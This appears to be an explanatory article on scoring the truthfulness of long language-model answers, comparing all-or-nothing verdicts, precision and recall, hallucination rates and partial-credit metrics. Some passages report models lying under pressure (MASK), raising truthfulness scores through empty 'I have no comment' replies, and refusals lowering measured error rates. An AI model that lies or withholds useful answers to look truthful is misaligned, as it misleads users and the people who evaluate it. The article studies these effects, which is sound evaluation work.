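# Measuring the truthfulness of long answers from language models: whole-answer verdicts, item-by-item scores and partial credit

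## What does it mean to score a long answer for truthfulness?

A large language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce an answer to almost any question a person types. The answers read fluently whether or not they are true. To find out how often they are true, researchers ask a model questions with known answers and score its output against those answers. Developers use these scores to compare models and to decide whether a change in training helped.

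The *truthfulness* of an answer is the degree to which its claims are true. A *hallucination* is a false or unsupported statement that an answer presents as fact. An unsupported statement can still be true, so it matters whether a study counted false statements or unsupported ones.

Short answers are fairly easy to score. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with a grading procedure) of 4,326 questions that each have one indisputable answer. Question writers could not ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, because "Chicago" and "the law firm Sidley & Austin" would both be right, so they had to ask which city or which company. A *judge model*, a language model that grades another model's answers, marks each answer correct, incorrect or not attempted. The authors read 300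 graded answers and disagreed with the judge model's grade on two. Grading still requires some minor conventions. For example, the grading instructions in *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a later version, accept "San Francisco" without "California".

This ease came from leaving out long answers. Wei and colleagues note that models often write responses with dozens of factual claims, and they leave open whether a model that does well on short questions also writes accurate long texts. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had already split biographies from three commercial systems into statements of one fact each. A ChatGPT biography contained about 35 of these statements on average, and 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed statements that Wikipedia supported with statements that it did not. If one error fails the whole text, a biography with two thirds of its statements supported gets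 the same zero as a biography with a tenth supported.

Long answers also leave things out, which a fact-checker who reads only the answer will not notice. Some of their content can't be checked at all. For example, one system, a search engine coupled to a language model, copied a journalist's judgement that an actor's achievements would "surely prove to be as heroic" as those of his characters, which no encyclopedia can confirm or refute. Some labelling schemes allow for such cases. *JointCQ* (2025) has the label "unverifiable" as well as "correct" and "hallucinated".

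### Six answers to one question

A long answer does not have to be prose. A *multi-answer question* is a question whose correct answer is a set of several items, and the resulting list is the easiest kind of long answer to take apart. Take the question "Which countries border Switzerland?" The *reference list*, the set of correct items against which a grader compares an answer, is Germany, France, Italy, Austria and Liechtenstein. A model might give any of these answers:

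| | Answer | Correct items | False items | Missing items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Germany, France, Italy, Austria, Liechtenstein | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| B | Germany, France, Italy | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| C | Germany, France, Italy, Austria, Liechtenstein, Slovenia | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| D | Germany, France, Belgium, Luxembourg | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| E | "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| F | "Germany and France; I am not sure of the others" | 2 | 0 | 3 |

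B and F are *partial answers*, which give some of what the question asked for and nothing false. C and D are *contaminated answers*, which mix correct content with something false. E is a *refusal*, a response that declines to answer for whatever reason, and more specifically an *abstention*, a refusal that gives lack of knowledge as its reason. F is also a *partial abstention* because it abstains on only part of the question.

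A is clearly the most truthful answer, and few people would defend D. But reasonable people will rank B, C and F differently.

Someone who counts false statements puts B and F ahead of C, because C lists Slovenia, which does not border Switzerland. Someone who needs every neighbour, say to look up customs rules, might well put C first. A reader with a map can quickly rule out Slovenia, but nothing in B hints that Austria and Liechtenstein are missing. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026), a benchmark of list questions, describes the user's need as "the complete set of qualifying facts, without fabricated additions". A meets that need, but the description does not help much in choosing between B and C, because each fails one half of it.

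One can also argue that F is better than B, even though F names one country fewer. Most readers will take a bare list of three countries as complete, so B would give them the false impression that Switzerland has three neighbours, while F would not. *Truthful AI* (2021), a paper on what standards the statements of AI systems should meet, distinguishes between narrow and broad truthfulness. Narrow truthfulness means avoiding false statements, whatever a particular listener makes of them. Broad truthfulness also means not misleading people with true statements and being open about the limits of one's knowledge. B is truthful in the narrow sense but doubtful in the broad one. The paper adopts the narrow notion, largely because the broad one is too vague to turn into a precise standard. The definition of truthfulness given above is also narrow.

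Published grading rules also differ on how to grade B. Under the original SimpleQA rule, an answer is "incorrect" only if it contradicts the reference, and an incomplete answer that doesn't contradict it is "not attempted", so B would get the same grade as E. *Cortex* (2026) grades SimpleQA questions with a different instruction, which lists incomplete answers under "incorrect", so B would get the same grade as D. Both rules are for questions with a single answer, where half-complete responses are less of an issue, and neither is unreasonable there. When the question asks for a list, the choice of rule determines whether an answer that names three true neighbours is graded the same as no answer or the same as one that invents two.

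### Truth, completeness, support and honesty

Much of the quarrel over B, C and F comes from running together four properties that an answer can have independently.

*Truth of what the answer states* is what the word truthfulness refers to. By this standard A, B and F are equal, and E also contains nothing false. *Truthful AI* writes the ideal as a logical condition: for every statement $S$, if the system states $S$, then $S$ is true. A system that never states anything satisfies this trivially, so in a footnote the paper proposes also pursuing the reverse condition, that if something is true, the system would state it when asked.

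That reverse condition is *completeness*, which C has and B lacks. For a list question, completeness is easy to check against the reference list. For prose it is much harder, because there is no agreed list of what a biography, for example, must contain. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) describes most work on long answers as checking whether what the model wrote is correct, with less work on what it left out.

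*Support by a given source* often stands in for truth, because a grader needs something to check statements against. Sources can conflict, so Min and colleagues explicitly measure whether a chosen source supports a fact, not whether the fact is true regardless of source. A true statement therefore fails if the source omits it. In their data, the statement that Kang Ji-hwan had donated money to charities counted as unsupported because his Wikipedia page did not mention it.

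Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, checked claims from model-written biographies against web search results, and then against the subject's Wikipedia article. For the models that wrote at length, the share of claims that passed was about twenty percentage points lower with Wikipedia, even though the biographies were the same.

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) define the two competing rules in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*. Under *reference faithfulness*, an answer contains a hallucination if it makes even one claim that the reference doesn't support. Under *factual correctness*, it contains a hallucination only if some claim contradicts the reference or is a specific factual claim that is untrue. Suppose answer A added that the border with Italy is the longest of the five, which is true but not in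 the reference list. That claim would be a hallucination under reference faithfulness but not under factual correctness.

They then measured how often this matters, using short reference answers and human labels for factual correctness. With a faithfulness-style instruction, the judge model GPT-5.4 flagged as hallucinated 110 of 300 answers from one model that the human annotator had passed. With an instruction to judge factual correctness, it wrongly flagged only 20. It missed more hallucinations under the second instruction (13, against one under the first), but total errors fell from 111 to 33. Valjakka and colleagues add that splitting an answer into smaller pieces does not remove the confusion, because the grader still has to pick a rule for each piece.

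*Honesty* is whether a model states what it believes, so comparing its answer with the reference list doesn't measure it. Whether models have beliefs in the human sense is disputed. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses a working definition in which a model's belief is the answer it gives consistently to neutral questions. A lie is then a statement that departs from that belief, made with the intent that someone accept it as true. D could be honest if the model consistently places Belgium on the Swiss border. E could be dishonest if the same model names all five countries when someone rephrases the question. Across 27 models, Ren and colleagues found that more computing power in training was correlated with more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honesty under pressure (−0.60), so a high accuracy score is poor evidence of honesty.

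F's "I am not sure" is also valuable only if it is honest. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, propose to reserve the word hallucination for confident errors. Expressing doubt then becomes a third option besides answering and abstaining, provided that the doubt is real. By real doubt they mean that the model would probably give a conflicting answer if asked again. One could test this by asking the Switzerland question twenty times and checking whether the other neighbours change from one answer to the next.

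Scoring methods differ in how they treat hedged claims. If C had included "and possibly Slovenia", it would contain no hallucination as Yona and colleagues define it, but the SimpleQA rule still counts a hedged contradiction as incorrect. *HalluScore* (2026), by contrast, labels cautious answers "no hallucination", even some that are partly inaccurate, and notes the inaccurate passage separately. In such a dataset, the label does not mean that everything in the answer is true.

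### Coarse and fine-grained scores

A *coarse score* is one verdict or grade for the whole answer. A *fine-grained score* combines separate judgments of the answer's parts. In a list, the parts are *items*, such as a country or a film. In prose, they are *claims*, short checkable statements that many papers call atomic facts.

Most fine-grained scores rest on two fractions. *Precision* is the share of what the answer states that is correct:

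$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{correct items stated}}{\text{all items stated}}$$

*Recall* is the share of the correct items that the answer states:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{correct items stated}}{\text{all items on the reference list}}$$

Slovenia costs C some precision, and the two missing countries cost B some recall. To get a single number, researchers usually take the harmonic mean of the two, called *F1*:

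$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs. An answer with a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1 has an F1 of about 0.18, where the ordinary average would be 0.55, so a model cannot get a good F1 by stating one safe fact and stopping. F1 also weighs precision and recall equally, a choice that doesn't suit a reader who minds invented items more than missing ones. Some benchmarks subtract points for wrong answers instead. Answer E has no items, so calculating its precision would mean dividing by zero, and each benchmark needs a convention for scoring such answers.

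Papers use different names for precision and recall. *Beyond Precision* (2026) uses "factual precision" and "factual recall". *Only Say What You Know* (2026) calls precision "factuality" and recall "helpfulness", and it measures recall against an expected number of correct claims because prose has no reference list of them. A reader who sees that a method improved "factuality" should check whether precision or recall changed.

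### How TruthfulQA separated truth from usefulness

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) is the best-known early attempt to keep truth and usefulness apart. It has 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, such as what happens if you smash a mirror. It counts an answer as truthful if the answer avoids asserting anything false. Lin, Hilton and Evans point out that a model could be perfectly truthful by this definition if it replied "I have no comment" to every question. They therefore scored answers separately for being *informative*, meaning that the answer reduces the uncertainty the question raised. They loosely compared the two scores to precision and recall.

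Human evaluators picked from a fixed set of labels, each with a score between 0 and 1. "I have no comment", in reply to an answerable question, got 1.0 for truth and 0.1 for information. B would get 1.0 for truth and, as a partial answer, 0.7 for information. C is harder to score because it lists five real neighbours and one false one, so an evaluator could defend either "mostly true", which had a truth score of 0.9, or "mixed true/false", which had a score of 0.1. The headline results counted an answer as true if it scored at least 0.5, so C would count as true under the first label but not under the second.

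The results show why informativeness needed its own score. With an ordinary prompt, the largest GPT-3 model gave true answers to 20% of the questions. With a prompt that told it to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain, it reached 58%, the best result among the models in the main test. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose only from 18% to 21%, so nearly all of the gain came from true answers that told the reader little. UnifiedQA, a tiny model with 60 million parameters, also reached 58% true, but only 8% of its answers were both true and informative. For the human participant, 94% of answers were true and 87% were both true and informative.

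These figures, and the paper's finding that larger models were less truthful, describe the models of 2021. Ren and colleagues report that the trend with size has since reversed. The two-part score was still in use in 2025, when Fu, Long and colleagues, in *Quantized but Deceptive?*, used it to test models compressed to take up less memory, with GPT-4o as the judge. Before compression, one version of Llama 3.1 scored 60% for truth and 27% for information. They multiplied the two percentages to get a combined score of 16.5%.

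Multiplying the percentage of true answers by the percentage of informative answers does not give the share that are both. For GPT-3 with the cautious prompt, the product would be 37%, but only 21% of its answers were both true and informative. Many of its true answers were empty and many of its informative answers were false, which a product of two averages cannot account for.

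## What does one verdict on the whole answer tell us, and what does it hide?

A grader gives a long answer a coarse score by reading the question, the reference and the answer, then assigning one label. The grader can be a person but is often a judge model. For example, *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025), a benchmark for systems that search documents before answering, uses a grading prompt that instructs the judge model to extract the final answer from the response, explain whether it differs meaningfully from the reference, and mark it "yes" or "no". The judge is also instructed not to solve the problem itself or argue for any other answer, so it doesn't need to know the subject.

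The verdict can also be a grade. *Faithfulness metric fusion* (2025) uses one prompt to get a label such as "Factual" and another to get an integer from 1 to 5, where 3 means somewhat correct. A model's overall score is then the share of its answers with the good label, or its average grade.

### What "correct" can mean

A long answer can match its reference in part, and then the label depends on the rule behind the word "correct".

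The strictest rule requires an answer to get every item right and add nothing false. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 900 research questions, calls an answer "fully correct" only if its set of items is identical to the reference set.

A more lenient rule, used in TruthfulQA, requires only that the answer contain no false statements. *MR-Align* (2025) grades TruthfulQA answers this way and also fails those with misleading claims, but it still passes "I don't know."

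A grader can also accept an answer if its main point is right. The judge model in *OpenSearch-VL* (2026) reads a long research report and marks "yes" if the correct answer appears anywhere in it, unless the report contradicts that answer. A report could pass even if it made many false statements about side issues.

A list has no single main point, so here the rule needs a cut-off. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) scores the similarity of a short answer to its reference between 0 and 1, usually as an F1 over words, and labels the answer correct from 0.8 upwards. The last column of this table applies the same cut-off to an F1 over countries:

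| | Answer | Every item right, none false | No false statement | Main point right (F1 ≥ 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | All five neighbours | pass | pass | pass |
| B | Three neighbours | fail | pass | fail (0.75) |
| C | All five and Slovenia | fail | fail | pass (0.91) |
| D | Two neighbours, two false | fail | fail | fail (0.44) |
| E | "I don't know" | fail | pass | fail (0) |
| F | Two neighbours, unsure of the rest | fail | pass | fail (0.57) |

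The same six answers therefore have an accuracy of 17%, 67% or 33%, depending on the rule. Reasonable people rank B and C differently, and so do the rules. B passes and C fails in the second-to-last column, while the last column reverses those verdicts. Under the strictest rule both fail, along with D and E. The verdict on B also depends on small details. A strict judge applying the *MR-Align* rule could fail B as misleading, since a bare list of three looks complete, and a cut-off of 0.7 instead of 0.8 would pass B in the last column.

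Judge models also don't always apply the rule they are given. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran found that verdicts on whole lists correlated poorly with human evaluation. They write that a judge model tends to accept a list when most of its elements look plausible, so a strict rule can become a main-point rule in practice. String matching errs by being too strict. *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models* (2025) criticises earlier work for marking partial answers as entirely wrong, and gives the example of an answer that names some of the teams Lionel Messi has played for.

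### Why longer answers fail more often

Suppose that each claim in an answer is true with probability $p$, independently of the others. An answer with $n$ claims is then wholly true with probability

$$P(\text{wholly true}) = p^n$$

With $p = 0.95$, this is 77% for an answer of 5 claims and 36% for one of 20. For 35 claims, about the length of the ChatGPT biographies in *FActScore*, it is 17%. The model is equally reliable per claim in all three cases. To reach 77% with 20 claims, it would need to get 98.7% of claims right, which means making about a quarter as many errors per claim.

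All-or-nothing scores therefore penalise models that write more, and are hard to compare between benchmarks whose answers differ in length. Length affects item-by-item scores much less. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran found that the length of the list had only a modest effect on theirs.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives a real example of the length effect. OpenAI tested the model on conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models. GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than those of GPT-5.4, but its responses contained a factual error only 3% less often. OpenAI attributes the difference to GPT-5.5 making more claims per response. The arithmetic makes this plausible. If the first figure means 23% fewer false claims, and GPT-5.4 wrote, say, 20 claims per response with 5% of them false, then GPT-5.5 would only have to write about 25 for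 the improvement per response to shrink to 3%.

However, the independence assumption is probably wrong for most long answers. A model that has confused two people with the same name will get both the birthplace and the career wrong. Models may also build on their own mistakes. *HalluHard* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, tests this by counting how many of the incorrect references in a model's first reply reappear in later ones.

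When errors cluster, more answers are wholly true than $p^n$ predicts. If each answer has 20 claims and 5% of all claims are false, the average answer contains one false claim. If false claims always occur four to an answer, only a quarter of the answers contain any, so 75% are wholly true instead of the 36% that $p^n$ predicts. In the extreme case, where every false claim is in an answer that is entirely false, 95% are wholly true. Errors can also be spread more evenly than chance would spread them. If every answer contains exactly one, no answer is wholly true. So 95% claim-level accuracy is compatible with any all-or-nothing score from 0 to 95%.

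*Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) checked 40 responses to questions about a collection of documents and found hallucinations in 12 of them. Four of Gemini's 10 responses contained hallucinations, with an average of four each. If these roughly 16 hallucinations had fallen on the ten responses at random, about eight responses would have contained at least one, twice as many as did. For ChatGPT, the same calculation gives about seven of 15 responses, and the study found six, so its errors hardly clustered. The samples are very small, but they suggest that a standard correction for clustering won't work for every model.

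Scores in Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran's benchmark also cluster at the extremes. Most models got zero on a large share of the questions, partly because the lists were badly formatted, and the strongest reasoning models tended to get a list either completely right or completely wrong. For those models, a single verdict on the whole list loses less information than it would if items were right or wrong independently of each other.

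### The share of bad answers and the share of bad statements

Since neither number determines the other, some benchmarks report both. *The Dawn After the Dark* (2024) introduced an early example, HaluEval 2.0. GPT-4 extracted the factual statements from each response and labelled them true, false or unknown. Only the false ones counted as hallucinations. The *macro hallucination rate* is the share of responses that contain at least one hallucinated statement. The *micro hallucination rate* is the share of hallucinated statements within each response, averaged over all responses.

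The two rates can rank models in opposite order. Consider two invented models that each answer 100 questions:

| | Claims per answer | Answers with one false claim | Macro rate | Micro rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terse model | 4 | 20 | 20% | 5% |
| Wordy model | 20 | 40 | 40% | 2% |

The terse model is more likely to give an answer with no errors, but a statement picked at random is more likely to be true if it comes from the wordy model.

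This happened with real models too. On HaluEval 2.0's biomedical questions, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 had a macro rate of 34.9% and a micro rate of 15.1%, while its successor, text-davinci-003, had 46.4% and 14.3%. The newer model had errors in more of its answers but a slightly smaller share of false statements. The order also reversed in finance and open-domain questions, but not in science or education. Dividing the micro rate by the macro rate gives the average share of false statements in answers with errors, which was 43% for the older model and 31% for the newer one. *The Dawn After the Dark* attributes such mismatches to some models writing shorter responses with fewer facts.

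The micro rate is an average over responses, so a short response counts as much as a long one. Suppose a model gives one response with only one claim, which is false, and another with 19 claims, all true. Its micro rate is 50%. A paper that pools the claims from both responses would report 5%, because one of the 20 claims is false.

More recent figures show the same kind of reversal. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* gives o3 a slightly lower share of incorrect claims than GPT-4o (12.7% against 12.9%) but a higher share of responses with a major incorrect claim (22.0% against 20.6%). The o3 responses also contained more correct claims on average (7.7 against 6.8). The difference in the share of incorrect claims is tiny, so it is safer to say that the models tied on claims and that o3 did somewhat worse on responses. The response-level rates count only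 major errors, so they are much lower than rates for any error would be.

Refusals, like length, can reverse a ranking of models. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measured how often five code-writing models refer to software packages that don't exist, with about 40,000 responses per model. GPT-5.4-mini was the worst per package mentioned (5.02% invented) but the best per response (2.15% with an invented package). The main reason is that it refused 31.5% of the prompts, and a refusal counts as a response but mentions no packages. Without the refusals, its rate per response is about 3.1%, much closer to the 3.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the worst model on that measure.

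### Strict and graded scores on the same questions

*TruthTorchLM* (2025), a software library for predicting whether model outputs are true, rejects a single truthfulness score for a long text because it lacks granularity. To see how much this matters, one needs both kinds of score for the same answers. Gupta and colleagues provide them. Some of their questions have a single answer and others ask for a set, and a judge model checks each submitted item against the reference. They then compute an F1 for each question, and also sort each answer into one of four categories:

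- *Fully correct*: all the reference items and nothing else, like answer A.
- *Correct with extraneous answers*: all the reference items plus something false, like C.
- *Partially correct*: some of the reference items but not all, with or without false ones, like B, D and F.
- *Fully incorrect*: none of the reference items, like E.

Even these four categories hide something, since B and D end up together although half of D is false. These are the results for the four systems with the highest fully correct rates, in percent:

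| System | Fully correct | Fully incorrect | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research Agent | 66.1 | 10.0 | 81.9 |
| GPT-5 Pro High Reasoning | 65.2 | 14.1 | 79.0 |
| GPT-5 High Reasoning | 59.4 | 19.9 | 73.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 56.6 | 12.8 | 76.9 |

The last two systems swap places because GPT-5 gave more fully correct answers, but Gemini 3 Pro did better on the rest. Their average F1 on those remaining answers, calculated from the table, was about 0.34 for GPT-5 and 0.47 for Gemini 3 Pro. The confidence intervals of the two fully correct rates overlap (each is about 3 points either way), so GPT-5's lead on the strict score may be due to chance. But even if the two systems are equally likely to give a fully correct answer, the strict score would not show that GPT-5 gave nothing useful on a fifth of the questions and Gemini 3 Pro on an eighth.

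Gupta and colleagues draw a different lesson from the gap of roughly 15 points between the leader's two scores, which they call the "last mile problem". They argue that it validates strict scores, because a system that finds most items but can't tell when to stop is not reliable. They seem right that such a system is unreliable, but the gap is a weak argument for strict scores, because any system that sometimes gets part of a list will have one. A fully correct answer has an F1 of 1 and every other answer has at least 0, so the average F1 can never be lower than the fully correct rate, and partly correct answers raise it above that rate. On single-answer questions the two scores are identical by definition, so the gap on the list questions alone must be larger than 15 points.

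The size of the gap also depends on what counts as a part. *DeepWideSearch* (2025) asks for whole tables and scores them in three ways: an all-or-nothing success rate, an F1 over rows and an F1 over cells. A table of ten rows and five columns with one wrong cell would get 0 for success, 0.9 over rows and 0.98 over cells.

In *Trust Before Fusion*, Eletter, Aijaz and Nakov (2026) compared methods for answering questions in prose from retrieved text and images, some of which they had deliberately falsified. A judge model gave each whole answer one of four labels, from supported to unsupported. On 25 of the 110 questions, the researchers also split the answers into claims and judged each claim. The method that used all the retrieved material averaged 0.699 on both scores. The top method changed, but the margins were small. One method led another by 0.816 to 0.804 on whole answers and trailed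 it by 0.828 to 0.833 on claims. Given the small subset, the two scores seem to agree more than they disagree. The whole-answer judge could still be badly wrong in individual cases. For example, it gave full credit to an answer about a man named William Post that contained incorrect biographical details.

Counting the answers that contain any hallucination can also make a model look much worse than a graded score does. In *RubberDuckBench* (2026), which has 15 questions about computer code, o3 was among the best models on a graded rubric, yet 10 of its 15 answers contained a hallucination. Three other models hallucinated in only 7 answers each but scored lower overall, mostly because they left things out. Grok 4 had both the highest score and the fewest answers with hallucinations (6), so higher scores don't always come with more hallucinations.

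### When one verdict is enough

Checking a biography of 35 claims one by one takes 35 judgments, and someone has to split the text into claims first. A coarse verdict takes one judgment and no splitting. Gupta and colleagues say the single-answer format of earlier benchmarks made grading cheap, scalable and objective. Some of these advantages carry over to long answers, depending on the rule for reaching the verdict. Two graders who agree on which countries an answer names must also agree on whether the list is exact, but they can easily disagree on whether the answer's main point is right. A single verdict also saves no work if the grader matches items one by one to reach it, as in *DeepSearchQA*, where the same matches are enough to compute F1.

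A coarse verdict can also serve as a first filter. *KGHaluBench* (2026) checks whether a response fits the description of the person or thing the question is about, then counts incorrect facts only in the responses that pass. This avoids checking the details of an answer about the wrong person.

The best reason to use an all-or-nothing score is that for some purposes a partly right answer is useless. A program that depends on an invented package will not run, even if all its other packages exist. A list of a patient's drug allergies that leaves out penicillin is dangerous even if the other four entries are right. In such cases, longer answers should tend to score lower, because they are more likely to have an error that makes them unusable.

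## How much credit should a partly correct answer get?

An incomplete list of drug allergies may deserve no credit, but most partly correct answers deserve some. How much depends on what is wrong with the answer. When a model is asked which countries border Switzerland, its answer can be incomplete, like B, which names three of the five. It can be too vague, like "five other European countries", which is true but gives the reader little information. It can also name all five and add something true that nobody asked about, such as that the border with Italy is the longest, or something false, as C does with Slovenia.

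Adding a false statement makes an answer less truthful, but leaving it incomplete or vague only makes it less informative. A partial-credit scale combines both faults in a single score, so its designer has to decide how much missing information is as bad as one false statement.

### Eight classes in order

In *How Correct Is Your Answer?*, Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues (2026) compare each answer with a reference answer and sort it into one of eight classes. They call the two kinds of addition "overinclusive-valid" and "overinclusive-invalid", but the table uses plainer names.

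| Class | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Same as the reference | A |
| Equivalent | Same meaning in other words | "Its five neighbours are Austria, France, Germany, Italy and Liechtenstein" |
| Alternative correct | Different from the reference but also right | "Austria", if the question asks for one neighbour and the reference is "Italy" |
| True addition | Correct, plus extra information that is true | All five, and that the border with Italy is the longest |
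| Partial | Only part of what the question asks for | B |
| False addition | Correct, plus extra information that is false or unsupported | C |
| Invalid | Wrong | "Spain and Poland" |
| Contradictory | Contradicts the reference or rejects the question's premise | "Switzerland has no land borders" |

The first three classes tie for the top rank. True additions rank equal to them or just below. Partial answers rank next, then false additions, then invalid answers. Contradictory answers rank equal to invalid ones or just below them.

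This order puts B ahead of C because it treats one invented country as worse than two missing ones. But Yotkova and colleagues present the order as a design choice, and write that "there is no taxonomy-free notion" of how correct an open-ended answer is. They let users swap some neighbouring classes, such as partial answers and true additions, to suit an application. Partial answers and false additions are also neighbours, so a user who cares more about completeness could presumably put C ahead of B.

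Each answer gets only one label, so answers with two faults are hard to classify. Answer D misses three countries and invents two, so it fits neither "partial" nor "false addition". It would probably be labelled "invalid", like an answer that gets nothing right. Vague answers have no label of their own either and would presumably count as "partial".

### How CAP scores an answer

An order says which of two answers is better but not by how much. To get a number between 0 and 1, Yotkova and colleagues built a metric called Context-Aware Precision, or CAP. A small language model first rewrites the question and the reference as one statement ("Germany, France, Italy, Austria and Liechtenstein border Switzerland"), and does the same for the question and the model's answer. A second program, a natural language inference model, then reads two statements and estimates the probability that the first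 implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Each direction gets a score:

$$D(x \to y) = P(x \text{ implies } y) + 0.30 \times P(\text{neither})$$

CAP is a weighted average of the two directions, where $r$ is the reference statement and $a$ the answer statement:

$$\text{CAP} = 0.85 \times D(r \to a) + 0.15 \times D(a \to r)$$

The first direction measures whether the reference supports everything in the answer, so additions lower the score. The second measures whether the answer covers everything in the reference, so omissions lower the score. These roughly correspond to precision and recall, with precision counting almost six times as much. Yotkova and colleagues chose the two weights by trying several combinations on 1,000 answers that they kept out of the final test.

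Suppose the inference model always gives the right verdict with complete certainty. The reference implies B, but B does not imply the reference, so B gets $0.85 \times 1 + 0.15 \times 0.30 = 0.895$. The answer with the remark about the Italian border implies the reference, but the reference doesn't mention border lengths, so that answer gets only $0.85 \times 0.30 + 0.15 \times 1 = 0.405$. CAP therefore ranks an incomplete answer far above a complete one with a harmless extra detail, which is the reverse of the intended order. An answer that gives "Austria" where the reference has "Italy" gets only 0.30, even though it is fully correct, because neither implies the other.

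Among answers that human annotators had classified, partial answers scored 0.78 on average, true additions 0.50, false additions 0.38 and alternative correct answers 0.32.

CAP's scores still follow the class order much better than those of the older metrics in the comparison. On 7,827 test answers, their rank correlation with the order was 0.604, against 0.269 for COMET, a metric from machine translation research that did best among the five baselines. Given two answers from classes of different rank, CAP scored the better one higher 77.7% of the time, compared with 61.1% for COMET and 50% for guessing. None of the baselines was a judge model, the kind of grader most recent benchmarks use, so the comparison does not show whether CAP would beat one.

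The figure drops to 69.5% when an answer with a true addition is compared with one with a false addition. This comparison matters most for truthfulness, and the worked example suggests why it is hard. The reference mentions neither the length of the Italian border nor Slovenia. If the inference model treats Slovenia as merely unmentioned, C gets 0.405, the same as the answer with the true remark. C drops to 0.15 only if the model treats the reference list as complete or draws on geography learned in training. CAP improves on the older metrics, which were below chance on this pair, but it is still wrong in about three cases out of ten.

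When a true addition was compared with a partial answer, CAP's scores matched the intended order only 16.3% of the time. Yotkova and colleagues allow the order of these two classes to be reversed, which would make the same scores right in about 84% of pairs. This part of the result therefore depends on which of the two permitted orders is used.

The test answers are also short. The questions come from school and university multiple-choice tests, and a language model wrote each answer to a specification, for instance by adding one short false remark to the reference answer. In a second test, three models gave their own answers to about 1,000 of the questions each, with instructions to use one short sentence if possible and never more than three. Annotators found a false addition in only 29 of the 2,997 answers. Such mixtures were common in the *FActScore* biographies, so the second test had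 very few examples of the class that matters most in long text. The rewriting step also works poorly on longer material. When the question came with a passage of context, a third of the rewritten statements failed, and another tenth changed the meaning.

### True but vague

"August 4, 1961", "1961" and "the 1960s" are all correct answers to the question of when Barack Obama was born, but a grader who compares them with the full date will usually fail the last two. *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) proposed a scoring method for such answers called GRANOLA, short for "granularity of labels". Each question gets a list of reference answers ordered from most specific to vaguest, for example "Westcliff-on-Sea", "Essex" and "England" for the birthplace of the actress Fiona Lewis.

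A grader then reports two numbers. *Accuracy* is 1 if the answer matches any reference on the list and 0 otherwise. *Informativeness* depends on the position $i$ of the most specific match:

$$\text{informativeness} = e^{-\lambda (i-1)}$$

The top reference always earns 1, and the constant $\lambda$ sets how fast credit falls from there. With $\lambda = 0.5$, "Essex" earns 0.61 and "England" 0.37. With $\lambda$ close to zero, all three answers earn nearly the same credit. The second number is necessary, as it was in TruthfulQA, because a model that answers every question about a birthplace with "Earth" is never wrong.

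Yona and colleagues used this to argue that ordinary scoring underestimates models' knowledge. Asked several times when the economist Mark Bils was born, ChatGPT gave "March 22, 1958", "May 19, 1958" and "August 15, 1958", which suggests that it had the year right and made up the rest. So the researchers sampled several answers to each question and had a model state what the answers had in common, in this case "1958". When matches at any level of detail counted as correct, this method raised accuracy by nearly 20 points on average. Accepting vaguer matches made little difference for ordinary answers, because the models of the time tended to give a specific answer even when it was wrong.

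A weakness of the exponential weights is that they depend on an answer's position in the list, not on how much information it gives. For the question of where Marcel Gaumont died, a language model wrote the list "Paris", "Île-de-France" and "France". With $\lambda = 0.5$, "France" gets 0.37. If the list had left out "Île-de-France", "France" would be second and would get 0.61, although it would be no more useful.

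### Where the weights come from

Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, spell out their weights unusually fully. Their grader, FactForm, is for short answers. A judge model sees the question, the references, a note of facts that the system retrieved from Wikipedia without looking at the answer, and the answer itself. It fills in a form, and a program turns the form into a score:

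| Outcome | Score |
|---|---|
| Answer matches a reference, or the note supports it | 1 |
| Vaguer than every reference; note silent | 0.85 |
| Different from the references; note silent; judge model believes it correct | 0.75 |
| Only some of several requested items; note silent | 0.6 |
| Different from the references; note silent; judge model unsure | 0.5 |
| Several candidates with no choice between them | 0.25 |
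| Note contradicts it, or judge model believes it wrong, or no real answer | 0 |
| False statement about the very thing asked | multiply the score by 0.25 |

The final score is 90% this number and 10% the judge model's estimate of the probability that a careful fact-checker would accept the answer. Without that 10%, and assuming a silent note, A would get 1, B and F 0.6, D 0.15 and E 0. C would most likely get 0.25, losing three quarters of its credit because of one invented country.

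FactForm's intermediate scores allow for the grader's own uncertainty, so 0.6 doesn't mean "this answer contains 60% of what it should". FactForm is meant to predict a yes-or-no human verdict, and Feng and colleagues wanted judgments that a grader easily confuses to get similar scores. Confusing "vaguer" with "equivalent" therefore changes the score by 0.15 instead of a whole point. A weight can also represent how much an answer is worth to the reader, as in GRANOLA, and there is no reason the two kinds of weight should agree.

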